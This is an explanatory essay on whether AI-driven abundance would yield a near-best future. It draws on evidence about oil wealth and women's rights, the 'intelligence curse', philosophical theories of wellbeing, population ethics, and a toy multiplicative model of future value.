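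Inglehart's theory gives a reason to expect that wealth made by AI would make people more tolerant, since people who feel safe have less cause to resent outsiders. The sociologist Robert Brym had pointed to contrary trends in China, Russia and the United States. Inglehart replies in *After Postmaterialism* that he never predicted steady progress under all conditions, because values change from one generation to the next when security rises. If security is enough, AI could do as much for tolerance as the long boom after 1945 did, provided that children grow up confident of getting a share of the wealth.

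### What oil money did

Oil wealth is the closest existing test. A government can earn a great deal from oil while employing few people and taxing almost nobody, so an oil-rich state can have high incomes without the working life that usually comes with them.

Many oil-rich states have remained illiberal. The Hoover Institution describes most oil countries as rich but "impervious to liberal institutions". Inglehart and Welzel's explanation is that countries such as Kuwait grew rich without modernising. Their people did not go through the long shift from farms to factories and then to offices, which spread skills and independence elsewhere. Welzel and Inglehart argue in *The Role of Ordinary People in Democratization* that democracy becomes effective when ordinary people acquire both resources and the values that go with them. This explains the oil states well, but it is a problem for optimists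 who rely on security alone, because AI could also make people rich without those changes.

*Oil, Islam, and Women* (Ross 2008) gives a more specific explanation, based on jobs. Oil exports raise the value of a country's currency, so imported clothes become cheaper than local ones, and the factories where women in poor countries often find their first paid work close. The oil money also pays for construction and retail, which in many of these countries employ mainly men. Husbands earn more and governments hand out more, so families have less need for a second income. Fewer women then meet at work, organise and press for their rights.

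Ross tested this on 169 countries. A rise of $1,280 per person in yearly oil income, after extraction costs, was associated with a fall of about two percentage points in women's share of parliamentary seats (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4), even after he allowed for the benefits of the extra income. Women held 12.5% of seats on average, so this is a drop of about a sixth. Once he took account of oil, the size of a country's Muslim population had no significant effect.

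He also compared three mostly Muslim neighbours that had been under French rule.

| Around 2003 | Algeria | Morocco | Tunisia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,915 | $1,278 | $2,214 |
| Oil income per person | $937 | $0 | $61 |
| Textile and clothing exports per person | $0.09 | $94 | $287 |
| Women's share of seats in parliament | 6.2% | 10.8% | 22.8% |

Morocco's government promoted textile exports in 1969 to find jobs for men, but the factories preferred unmarried women because they could be paid less. Women made up three-quarters of the textile workforce by 1980. In the early 1990s a coalition of women's groups and trade unions collected over a million signatures for reform of the family laws, and after years of opposition and death threats they won much of what they wanted. Algeria was richer, and its people held less conservative religious views, but it had few such factories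 and far fewer women in paid work.

Mavisakalyan and Tarverdi, in *Oil and Women*, checked whether oil was the cause by using differences in how much oil countries had in the ground, which the treatment of women can't affect. They confirmed that oil production reduces women's share of jobs and political posts, but they also found that oil production increases women's employment in services, which Ross's basic model had ruled out. When they measured oil wealth as a share of the economy instead of per person, its link with women's employment was no longer significant. The share may be the closer parallel to AI, which would replace wages as a source of income, but it is a less reliable measure because any country with little other industry scores highly on it.

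Ross's mechanism would not fully apply to AI. Oil gave men an advantage by closing women's workplaces and expanding men's, while full automation would put both men and women out of work. Women in rich countries also have the vote, education and organisations already. The greater danger is to groups that have not yet won their rights, since they could no longer organise at work or make themselves too useful to ignore.

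The evidence on oil and democracy is less settled. Ross believes that oil hinders democracy, but Geddes, in *What Causes Democratization*, describes research that separated a country's dependence on oil from its general level of development. It found that development had a strong positive effect on democracy and that dependence on oil had no effect. This counts against the view that oil does harm, but it gives optimists little support, because it also suggests that oil money does not promote democracy as development does.

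Norway is the usual counterexample. It earns about 30% of its public revenue from oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a state fund, and is among the most tolerant countries in the world. But it was already democratic in the nineteenth century, when its income was similar to many poor countries' today. Norwegian women already worked in shops and services when the oil money arrived, so the oil did not push them out of work, and most Norwegian adults still have jobs. Norway therefore shows that a free society can stay free after a windfall. This is a hopeful precedent for rich democracies with AI, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody worked, or whether a windfall can make an intolerant society tolerant.

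Oman is a better test of security without freedom. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare it with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same income from natural resources per person and was also ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share their wealth when they fear being overthrown. Yet in Ross's data, Oman was among the Middle Eastern states with the fewest women in parliament and the weakest rights for women. Those figures are now over twenty years old, and Inglehart could answer that Omanis who grew up secure were still young at the time. Saudi Arabia has since relaxed many of its restrictions on women, but it did so while trying to reduce its dependence on oil. In 2018, in the weeks before it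 allowed women to drive, it also jailed some of the women who had campaigned for that right.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the lesson of the oil states to AI. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people both because people produce taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power. States build schools and courts, and firms offer good pay, mostly to get more out of productive people. If machines do the work, this spending no longer brings a return. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have less reason to fund the schools.

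Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could make the state both less dependent on its citizens and more powerful.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *The Intelligence Curse*. One doubted the usual account of oil and mineral wealth, and argued that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Drago and Laine contrast, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The reply cited research finding that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions over time. Another reader thought that economic incentives act slowly, and that an AI-aided coup or propaganda would end popular control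 much sooner. Drago and Laine's side answered that the two dangers are connected, because coups become easier once people have no economic role.

Pensions are a stronger objection. Democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners, who will never work again, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. So the first of Drago and Laine's reasons for looking after people can disappear without much harm as long as the second remains. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can break the curse, and cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They also want technology that keeps people useful and spreads power. *Position* (2026) recommends taxing the use of AI early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

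The curse is also more likely to leave people powerless than poor, since a ruler would give up so little by sharing. Oman's rulers gave their people healthcare without giving them much say in government. An AI state could do the same on a larger scale, which would satisfy premise 3 but leave premise 4 unsupported.

### Does past progress predict more?

Forethought gives several reasons not to expect moral progress to continue simply because it has continued for so long. One is that people today judge the past by values that the past produced, so people would probably have approved of history whatever direction it had taken. Someone who thinks that more happy lives make the world better could see the fall in family size as a great loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its birth rate had never dropped below four children per woman.

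The best answer is that some people at the time wanted these changes too. Enslaved people in 1800 did not need modern values to want their freedom, and women campaigned for the vote before most men thought they should have it. Their testimony is good evidence that ending slavery and letting women vote were real improvements. But no victim can testify on questions such as how many people there should be, so this kind of evidence can't settle them.

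Forethought also suggests that liberal values may have spread through luck. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. They might be far more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Optimists can reply that some improvements appeared under very different systems. Ross notes that the Soviet government moved women in Central Asia into public life by decree, so a Soviet victory might not have reversed that improvement. The spread of free speech probably depended much more on who won.

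A third reason is that future victims, like today's chickens, may be unable to campaign for themselves as past victims did. People could design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain, even if keeping them in servitude is wrong. People who are never born can't object either, although on some moral views it is a loss when happy people don't come to exist.

People have sometimes spoken up for others who could not speak for themselves. Most British campaigners against slavery had never been slaves, reformers took young children out of factories, and Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. Wealth and free time could produce many more such campaigners, and AI might help them show what an animal or a digital mind feels. But people have campaigned for animals for two centuries, and factory farms now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year.

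## Is getting what you want the same as living well?

According to premise 5, a world in which people have what they want is close to the best humanity could achieve. That would be hard to believe if someone could have everything she wants and still live badly. Whether this can happen depends on what wellbeing is, the term philosophers use for what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of wellbeing into three groups, and philosophers still mostly use his scheme.

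Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Preference theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples are knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and appreciating true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty.

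The word "satisfied" can hide the difference between hedonism and preference theory. A man whose wife is secretly unfaithful may feel satisfied with his marriage, but he doesn't have the faithful wife he wants. Most preference theories count whether he actually has what he wants, even if having it makes him feel nothing.

### Why the theories agree today

In a poor world these disagreements hardly matter. Curing a child's malaria spares her pain, gives her something she badly wants and lets her go back to school and her friends, so it is good for her on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this agreement depends on how the world happens to be. People can help each other mostly by providing money, health care or education, which are useful for almost any purpose, and most things on objective lists are also enjoyable.

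Forethought expects the agreement to end once people have all the health and money they can use, and can use technology to pursue one kind of wellbeing. A hedonist might then want to create what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss who know nothing, have no friends and never grow. On an objective list theory, a future full of them would lose almost everything of value. But if only experience matters, a future full of scholarship, friendship and hard-won achievement would waste resources that could have supported more bliss.

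A preference theorist's view of these beings depends on what the beings want. If they want only for their bliss to continue, they have everything they want. If the bliss leaves them with no wants, there is nothing to satisfy. Engineers could also produce the opposite, a being whose wants are all satisfied but who feels very little.

### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose the next two years from a large library of experiences. Nobody would need to stay outside to look after others, since everyone could plug in.

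Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine for life. We want to do things as well as experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people did not make. If we are right to refuse, something besides experience matters and hedonism is false.

The best hedonist reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is to explain away our refusal to use the machine. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to miss it, because they can't lose themselves in a book or a game. They get more pleasure if they believe that novels and friendships matter for their own sake. So even if hedonism were true, we would be better off with the intuitions that make us refuse the machine. This reply weakens those intuitions as evidence, though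 it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Preference theory seems to pass the test easily if a person wants more than experiences. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants in the tank, because she never writes one. But if a woman cares only about how her life feels, and would not mind learning that all of it was an illusion, the machine gives her everything she wants. In a later discussion (1989), Nozick argued that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. A preference theorist has to disagree. Readers draw such different lessons from Nozick's few original paragraphs that *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares them to a Rorschach test.

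### Mistaken wants and distant ones

People often want things because they don't know enough. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) gives the example of a man who longs for cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual solution is to count only informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts.

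Informed preferences also cause problems. The philosopher James Griffin supposed that he would love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but noted that giving it to him now would not benefit him, because he hasn't learned to like it. We could avoid this problem by asking what his informed self would want his actual self to have, but the informed self might despise such an ignorant person and wish him ill. If we stipulate that the informed self must be benevolent, the theory becomes circular, because it defines what is good for someone as whatever a person who wants what is good for him would choose.

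Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends the simpler theory, which counts the wants people actually have. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because being ill will frustrate many of his other wants. I find this convincing about the pie, but it helps less with wants that don't frustrate others. John Rawls imagined a brilliant person whose main aim in life is to count blades of grass, and she may know what else she could do. A rich society could easily satisfy this want. Some preference theorists accept that this is the best life for her, while critics regard the example as a reason to reject the theory.

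Other wants are fulfilled without affecting the person who has them. Parfit imagines sympathizing with a stranger who has a disease that seems fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He suggests that preference theorists should count only wants about one's own life.

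Heathwood thinks this leaves out too much, since a devoted fan seems to benefit when her team wins. We could instead say that people benefit only when they know they got what they wanted, but that would imply that a wife isn't harmed by an affair she never discovers.

Wealth can't satisfy conflicting religious and political wants, but Parfit's restriction would make them less of a problem for the optimist. If only wants about one's own life count, someone who wants strangers everywhere to follow her religion is no worse off when they refuse.

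### Learning to want less

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in 1982 to ask why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, when a lack of options may have produced those wants. Wants that shrink to fit someone's circumstances are called adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship often learn to hope for very little, because hoping for more would only hurt, so a count of satisfied wants can hide how deprived they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women who grew up expecting no schooling or property. She proposed judging societies by what people are able to do and be.

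A woman who never went to school may not miss it, and Heathwood admits that preference theory may be unable to explain what is wrong with such a life. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, he offers a partial defence, arguing that we should judge each possible life by the wants the person would have in that life. Someone may have no interest in an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if she tried it, so trying it would be better for her than her usual dull dinner. In the same way, the woman might be better off in a life where she had studied, wanted more and got it. The defence fails if the wider life creates wants that it then frustrates. If school gave her ambitions that her society then blocked, the theory could recommend leaving her as she was.

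Abundance would remove much of the material hardship that makes people lower their hopes. But if AI left people comfortable but without power, they might have everything they wanted because they had given up wanting something important, a say in how their country is run.

### Wants that someone designed

Adapting to hardship takes years and often fails. A drug or a change to the brain could work much faster, and people could design new minds to have convenient wants from the start.

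Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have plenty. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before. Suppose a theory measures wellbeing by adding the strengths of your satisfied desires and subtracting the strengths of your frustrated ones. If the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your desire not to be an addict has a strength of 2, you gain 8 points a day, even though your life doesn't seem to have improved.

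Parfit's solution is to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, or about large parts of it. You would prefer not to be an addict, so on this view the drug makes your life worse. Heathwood doubts that the case makes sense. He thinks that if you strongly want an injection, know you are getting it and still want it while it happens, you must be enjoying it, and that a harmless daily pleasure is no worse than a morning coffee. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, he adds that only desires for things that genuinely attract us count towards wellbeing. If an addict feels driven to seek the next dose but doesn't find it appealing, getting it doesn't benefit her.

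These replies protect the theory from compulsions, but not from designed wants that the person enjoys. Heathwood describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new life in a city you dislike, with a career that bores you and friends you would never choose. You may never see your family again. But you will take a "complacency pill", which gradually makes you want all of this and stop missing your old life. You will get more of what you want than if you stay as you are. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, but he says he would refuse it himself and doesn't think refusing would be irrational.

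If he is right, a government that failed to give people what they wanted could make up for it by giving them the pill. But designing successors who are content with little might do less for their wellbeing than one would expect. The table compares three lives in which every want has a strength of 10.

| Life | Wants | Wants satisfied | Share satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80 − 20 = 60 |
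| Person designed to want one thing | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10 |
| Mind designed with many cheap wants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

If wellbeing is the share of wants that a person satisfies, both designed lives are perfect. If it is the total number she satisfies, the person who wants one thing is much worse off than the ordinary person, even though she has everything she wants. The mind with a thousand easily satisfied wants then has by far the best life, even if each want is only to see the next number in a sequence.

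Full satisfaction is currently fairly good evidence that a life is going well, because nobody can reliably make people want whatever they are going to get. Parents, priests and advertisers have tried, with limited success. Once designers can do it, widespread satisfaction may show only that they shaped people's desires to fit what people get.

A preference theorist could refuse to count wants that someone else manipulated. This is a natural reply for people who take the complacency pill, since the pill overrides wants they already had. It is harder to apply to a newly designed mind, which had no earlier wants to override. Human wants also come from genes and upbringing that nobody chooses, so the theorist would have to explain why a designer's influence is worse.

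### What people would want after reflection

Another reply is to count the wants people would have after long reflection rather than their present ones. Besides learning facts they had been missing, people would work out which of their wants conflict, listen to arguments they had never considered and decide which wants to keep. Forethought thinks advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulations of herself reflecting for millions of years.

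Forethought doubts that reflection would lead everyone to the same moral views. Reflection might narrow some disagreements, since many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. But people's views may also move further apart the more they reflect, so today's agreement may show only that hardly anyone has reflected very much.

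The comparison assumes that reflection does not reliably lead people to the same conclusions. Mathematicians with different hunches end up agreeing because a proof settles the matter, and moral reflection might be more like that. Forethought answers that if there is no objective moral truth, nothing can settle moral questions the way a proof does. Each person must decide how much to trust their first intuitions, which arguments to accept and how far they are willing to change. Even two people who became hedonists would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including some no human has ever had. If there is an objective moral truth, people may agree on it more often, but they might not care enough to act on it.

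Many people may not want to act on the values they would hold after long reflection. In Forethought's example, you might buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspect that, after countless years of thought, you would no longer see a reason to favour your partner over a stranger. People could also choose AI advisers who share their existing views, as politicians do with human advisers.

As far as wellbeing is concerned, it may not matter much whether people would want the same things after reflection. If one person would choose a monastery and another a life of parties, a rich society could provide both. Disagreement becomes serious when people must choose one future for everyone, for example by deciding what kinds of minds to create.

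### When is a satisfied person well off?

Some theories combine these ideas. Parfit suggests that a good life may need both pleasure and things like knowledge or love, and that neither is worth much without the other. He notes that hedonists often argue that only pleasure matters, because knowledge or love would be worth nothing to someone who took no pleasure in it. This argument assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts.

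| Theory | Is someone who has everything she wants necessarily well off? | What else does she need? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference theory, present wants | Yes, if wellbeing is the share of wants satisfied | Enough strong wants, if wellbeing is the total |
| Preference theory, informed or reflective wants | No | Wants that would survive full information or reflection |
| Hedonism | No | To enjoy her life |
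| Objective list | No | Goods such as knowledge and friendship |
| Combined view | No | Such goods, and to want or enjoy them |

Heathwood (2006) argues in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that pleasure is the experience of getting what one wants, and that the best versions of hedonism and preference theory are therefore the same. On his view, someone who knows she is getting what she wants can't fail to enjoy it.

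The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that preference theories in general get the order wrong. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be good to do so, and their wanting it isn't what makes it good. If that is correct, any theory that makes satisfied people well off by definition is false. Preference theorists can fairly reply that it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who will never care about it.

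On the other theories, abundance supplies only the means to live well, such as schools, medicine and free time, and how well people live depends on what they do with them. Abundance will help people live well on almost any of these theories, as long as they keep wanting friends, knowledge and a life that isn't an illusion. The danger comes when changing what people want is easier than providing it.

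## What would a world of satisfied people still lack?

Suppose abundance has made everyone alive rich, free and content, and their lives go well on any theory of wellbeing. Premise 5 could still be false, because a world can lack things that none of its inhabitants miss. Moorhouse and MacAskill list more than a dozen flaws that could persist in such a world, and expect there are many others nobody has thought of.

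### People whom nobody wanted to create

A contented population may choose to stay small. In such a population, parents have as many children as they want, and nobody alive would be better off if there were more people. Whether anything is lost by staying small is a question for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes.

On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Critical-level views subtract a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's wellbeing before adding, so a new person improves the world only if their wellbeing is above that level. Variable-value views combine total and average wellbeing, and in a simple version each extra person adds less value as the population grows.

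The table compares three imaginary worlds. The contented and crowded worlds use the same resources, and the expanded world also uses resources that the other two leave unused. The critical level is 15, and the variable-value score is average wellbeing multiplied by n/(n + 100 billion), where *n* is the number of people.

| World | People | Wellbeing of each | Total view | Critical-level view | Variable-value view |
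|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 100 billion | 100 | 10 trillion | 8.5 trillion | 50 |
| Crowded | 1 trillion | 20 | 20 trillion | 5 trillion | 18 |
| Expanded | 1 trillion | 100 | 100 trillion | 85 trillion | 91 |

The contented world is a tenth as good as the expanded one on both the total view and the critical-level view. It is half as good as the crowded world on the total view, but better than the crowded world on the critical-level view. It is more than half as good as the expanded world only on the variable-value view. If the critical level were 25, the crowded world would score −5 trillion, which is worse than having no people, even though everyone in it is glad to be alive.

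The length of lives matters too. Suppose the wellbeing in a life is the square root of its length in years. One life of 10,000 years is then worth 100, while a hundred lives of 100 years are worth 10 each, or 1,000 together. A total theorist would choose the hundred short lives. A critical-level theorist who subtracts 15 from the value of each life would choose the long one, because it adds 85 while the short lives together subtract 500. So a future full of digital workers that run for one task and then shut down could be wonderful on the total view and terrible on the critical-level view, however happy each worker was.

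It would be rash to assume that nothing is lost by having a small, happy population instead of a larger one. The simplest defence of that assumption is that people who never exist can't lose anything, which many people find obvious. But most people also think it would be wrong to create a child who would live in constant agony. Since they count the misery of possible people, they need a reason not to count their happiness. Philosophers have also proved that no theory of population can meet all of several conditions that seem hard to reject.

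### Beings who cannot ask for anything

Farmed animals and digital minds could suffer while having no vote or money of their own. Common-sense utopia, a future with a hundred billion free and happy people, excludes most of this suffering by definition. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that owners could keep digital minds just comfortable enough to work, which would leave the minds free of suffering but much worse off than they might have been.

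The same utopia has both an Earth left as "an untrammelled natural paradise" and very little animal suffering. But in nature, most young animals of many species starve, fall ill or get eaten, and people would have to interfere a great deal to prevent this. A reader commenting on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the 2025 post that launched MacAskill's essay series, worried that most wild animals may have bad lives and that humanity might never solve the problem. MacAskill replied that wild animals would be a vanishingly small part of the future population. The sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital minds could use the rest.

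People who will live in the distant future can't vote or buy anything today. A footnote in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) describes decision-makers who care 2% less about each successive year. In a variant of its example, they can make next year better by one unit, but doing so makes each year worse by a tenth of a unit for a million years, starting in 2250. If they choose in 2100, they count the whole loss as about a quarter of a unit, so they accept, and everyone alive at the time could be satisfied with the choice. Without discounting, the loss is about 100,000 units. The footnote's own figure is a loss of half a unit per year, which at 2% would add up to slightly more than the gain.

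### Goods that benefit no one

Some people think that nature and beauty have value even if nobody enjoys them. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked his readers to compare a very beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. In 1973 Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth painlessly destroying every animal and plant he could reach. No person would suffer, but many readers feel that he would be doing something wrong.

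A sceptic can answer that we can't picture Moore's beautiful world without imagining ourselves looking at it, so we may prefer it because we enjoy picturing it. This explanation is reasonable, but it works less well for Routley's case, where the reader imagines an act of destruction and still objects to it.

If unseen nature does matter, a contented society would probably protect the landscapes its members visit and neglect the places nobody goes, most of which are beyond Earth. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some environmentalists might want to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature reserve. Someone who thinks a planet of happy people is better than bare rock would see that reserve as a waste of nearly everything within reach.

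Variety could be another good of this kind. Engineers might find the best possible life and produce it trillions of times over. Each person would live superbly and gain nothing from being different, but the world might still be worse for containing only one kind of life. Equality is similar, because a world could be unequal even if everyone were happy with their choices. Some people might choose short, natural lives while others lived for thousands of years with enhanced minds. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would find a serious flaw in this world. The usual objection to this view is that making the long-lived people worse off would remove the inequality without benefiting anyone.

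### Goods that people ban or never discover

A free society can still ban things, as most countries ban most recreational drugs. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or likely to disturb public order. Changes to the brain that make new kinds of experience possible are an obvious candidate. Most people would not miss them, since nobody would know what they were like.

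There is some evidence that experiences can be far better than most people realise. Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, wrote that for a few seconds of the bliss he felt "one could give up ten years of life, perhaps all of life". Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he would have made the trade, but take his description as a sign of how intense experience can be. Other kinds of mind might be capable of much more intense experiences.

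Freedom gives the optimist a partial answer. A hundred billion people with time to experiment will probably find most of the good things that individuals can try for themselves, and they can copy each other's discoveries. Freedom helps less with goods that require a whole society to cooperate, or that the first generation to control advanced technology permanently bans.

### Why one flaw could matter so much

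Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, according to most moral outlooks, the world already contains a flaw of this size. A cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying each year from easily preventable diseases. Many religious believers think most people follow the wrong faith or none. An opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. These outlooks can't all be right, but if any of them is, most people live alongside a moral disaster without recognising it, so widespread approval of a future society would be weak evidence that it had no such flaw.

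Caution doesn't solve the problem, because many decisions can go wrong in either direction.

| Decision | One possible mistake | The opposite mistake |
|---|---|---|
| How many people to create | Leaving out vast numbers of happy people | Creating vast numbers whose lives are not good enough |
| What rights to give digital minds | Treating them as property | Letting them outvote humans and discard what is valuable in human life |
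| What to do with other star systems | Leaving them empty | Destroying wilderness that should have stayed untouched |
| How far values should change | Keeping the values of the early 21st century forever | Drifting into values that are worth nothing |
| How hard to look for moral errors | Overlooking a disaster | Becoming so vigilant that people lose their freedom |

Other entries on the list are more speculative. Future people might mishandle the ethics of infinite value, or misjudge whether they live in a simulation. They might also fail at acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between civilisations that can't communicate. An optimist can reasonably give each of these little weight. But some of these ideas are only decades old, so people probably haven't yet thought of everything that matters.

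### Multiplying five factors

A list of possible flaws doesn't show that any one of them would remove most of a world's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a very low score on one makes the whole product low. In one of their examples, a world scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021.

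They then imagine futures with five factors, each of which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the others. The average factor is 0.5, so the average future has a value of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The chance that a future exceeds a value *x* is

P(value > x) = 1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = −ln x

This formula puts the 75th percentile at 0.034 and the 99.9th at 0.48, so a future at the 75th percentile is only 7% as good as one at the 99.9th. To be at least half as good as the 99.9th percentile, a future must score 0.24. At that score, L is about 1.43 and the bracket is about 4.10, so the chance of exceeding it is 1 − 0.24 × 4.10, or about 1.5%. A future with equal scores on all five factors would need about 0.75 on each to reach 0.24.

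Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile but use the 99.9th in this example. At the 99.99th, the top value is 0.64 and only about 0.6% of futures are at least half as good, which is below the 1% they give as an example threshold for a fussy view.

### Should value multiply?

The result depends heavily on three assumptions, and Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the calculation only as a toy model.

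The least realistic assumption is that the factors are independent. A society that argues openly and corrects its mistakes should do better on many factors at once, while a tyranny could do badly on all of them. If the five factors always had the same score, the average value of a future would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, and 13% of futures would reach at least half the maximum value, even though the average score on each factor would stay the same.

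The equal chances are also arbitrary. If every factor scored at least 0.9, even the worst future would have a value of 0.59. Common-sense utopia already has happiness, freedom and very little suffering, so its scores shouldn't all be random. Suppose it scores 1 on three factors and has random scores on the other two. Its chance of reaching half of 0.48 would then be 42%, compared with 1.5% if all five scores were random. But this overstates the improvement if abundance would make those three factors perfect in every future. The best futures would then improve too, to about 0.96, and the chance of reaching half of that would be 17%.

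Whether value multiplies at all matters even more. It clearly does for some pairs of factors. On the total view, a population's value is its size times its average wellbeing, so a galaxy full of beings that feel nothing is worth nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the future to a person who has everything except good health. Someone with loving friends and money but severe depression may have a life closer to the average than to the best.

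But this comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the model does. A depressed person's friendships still seem to be worth something, and if her life is near the average, it is well above zero. Likewise, a world of happy, free and identical people lacks variety but still contains an enormous amount of joy. If a missing good only removes its own contribution, averaging the five factors would be better than multiplying them. The 99.9th percentile would then be 0.87, and 69% of futures would be at least half as good as that.

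| Model | Average future as a share of the top value | Futures at least half as good as the top |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent factors, multiplied | 15% | 6% |
| Five independent factors, multiplied | 7% | 1.5% |
| Ten independent factors, multiplied | 2% | 0.4% |
| Five factors with identical scores, multiplied | 17% | 13% |
| Five independent factors, averaged | 58% | 69% |

In every row, the top value is the 99.9th percentile for that model. Switching from multiplication to averaging changes the conclusion from "almost no future is mostly great" to "most are". The multiplicative model therefore shows how rare the best futures would be if value were fragile, but it can't show that value is fragile, because it assumes this.

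The right answer probably combines multiplication and addition. Size and quality multiply, while variety and equality might add a bonus to a world that is already good. Harms need to be subtracted, but the model leaves them out, since its values never fall below zero. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explains that the essays leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that neither he nor MacAskill thinks such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. Including them would lower the average value of the future.

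The model also treats the world as a single society. If the world instead contained a thousand separate communities, each with its own five random scores, and its value were the average across communities, it would score about 0.03 almost every time, while the best community would typically score about 0.5. Letting people live in different ways would protect the world from complete failure, but most of the possible value would still be missing unless the other communities recognised and copied the best one.

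### Why utopia seems close

A world of rich, free and happy people sounds almost perfect, which is puzzling if near-best futures are so rare. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to get used to improvements and want more. Someone may think her life would be nearly ideal with a better job. When she gets one, she finds her life better but notices other things that need to change. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people exaggerate the value of whatever is just within reach, including when they judge possible societies.

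MacAskill illustrates this with Cockaigne, a land in medieval myth where everyone stays young and has as much food and sex as they like. A medieval peasant might think that people in today's rich countries already live there. But those people can list many things wrong with their societies, and the inhabitants of common-sense utopia might be able to do the same.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show which judgment is mistaken. People may overrate a utopia before they reach it, or they may reach something close to the best and then underrate it because they have grown used to it. The peasant is right about how much better it is not to be hungry, which people living modern lives forget.

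Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that the treadmill comparison has another limit. People on a treadmill always feel that something is missing, but many of the flaws Moorhouse and MacAskill list wouldn't make anyone discontented.

### Good, and still far from the best

MacAskill estimates the value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10% of the best possible future, after earlier estimates of under 1% and then about 10%. In *Better Futures*, he gives an illustration with an 80% chance of survival and a future less than 10% as good as the best, and says both figures are close to his own views. The average future in the five-factor model is also worth about 7% of the maximum, but that result depends on using five factors rather than three or ten, so it doesn't confirm his estimate.

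The estimate affects what people who care about the long run should work on. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk of extinction and similar catastrophes would then add 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk. If surviving futures were worth only 1%, the ratio would be 396 instead of 36, so the change in MacAskill's estimate from under 1% to about 10% reduces the ratio about elevenfold.

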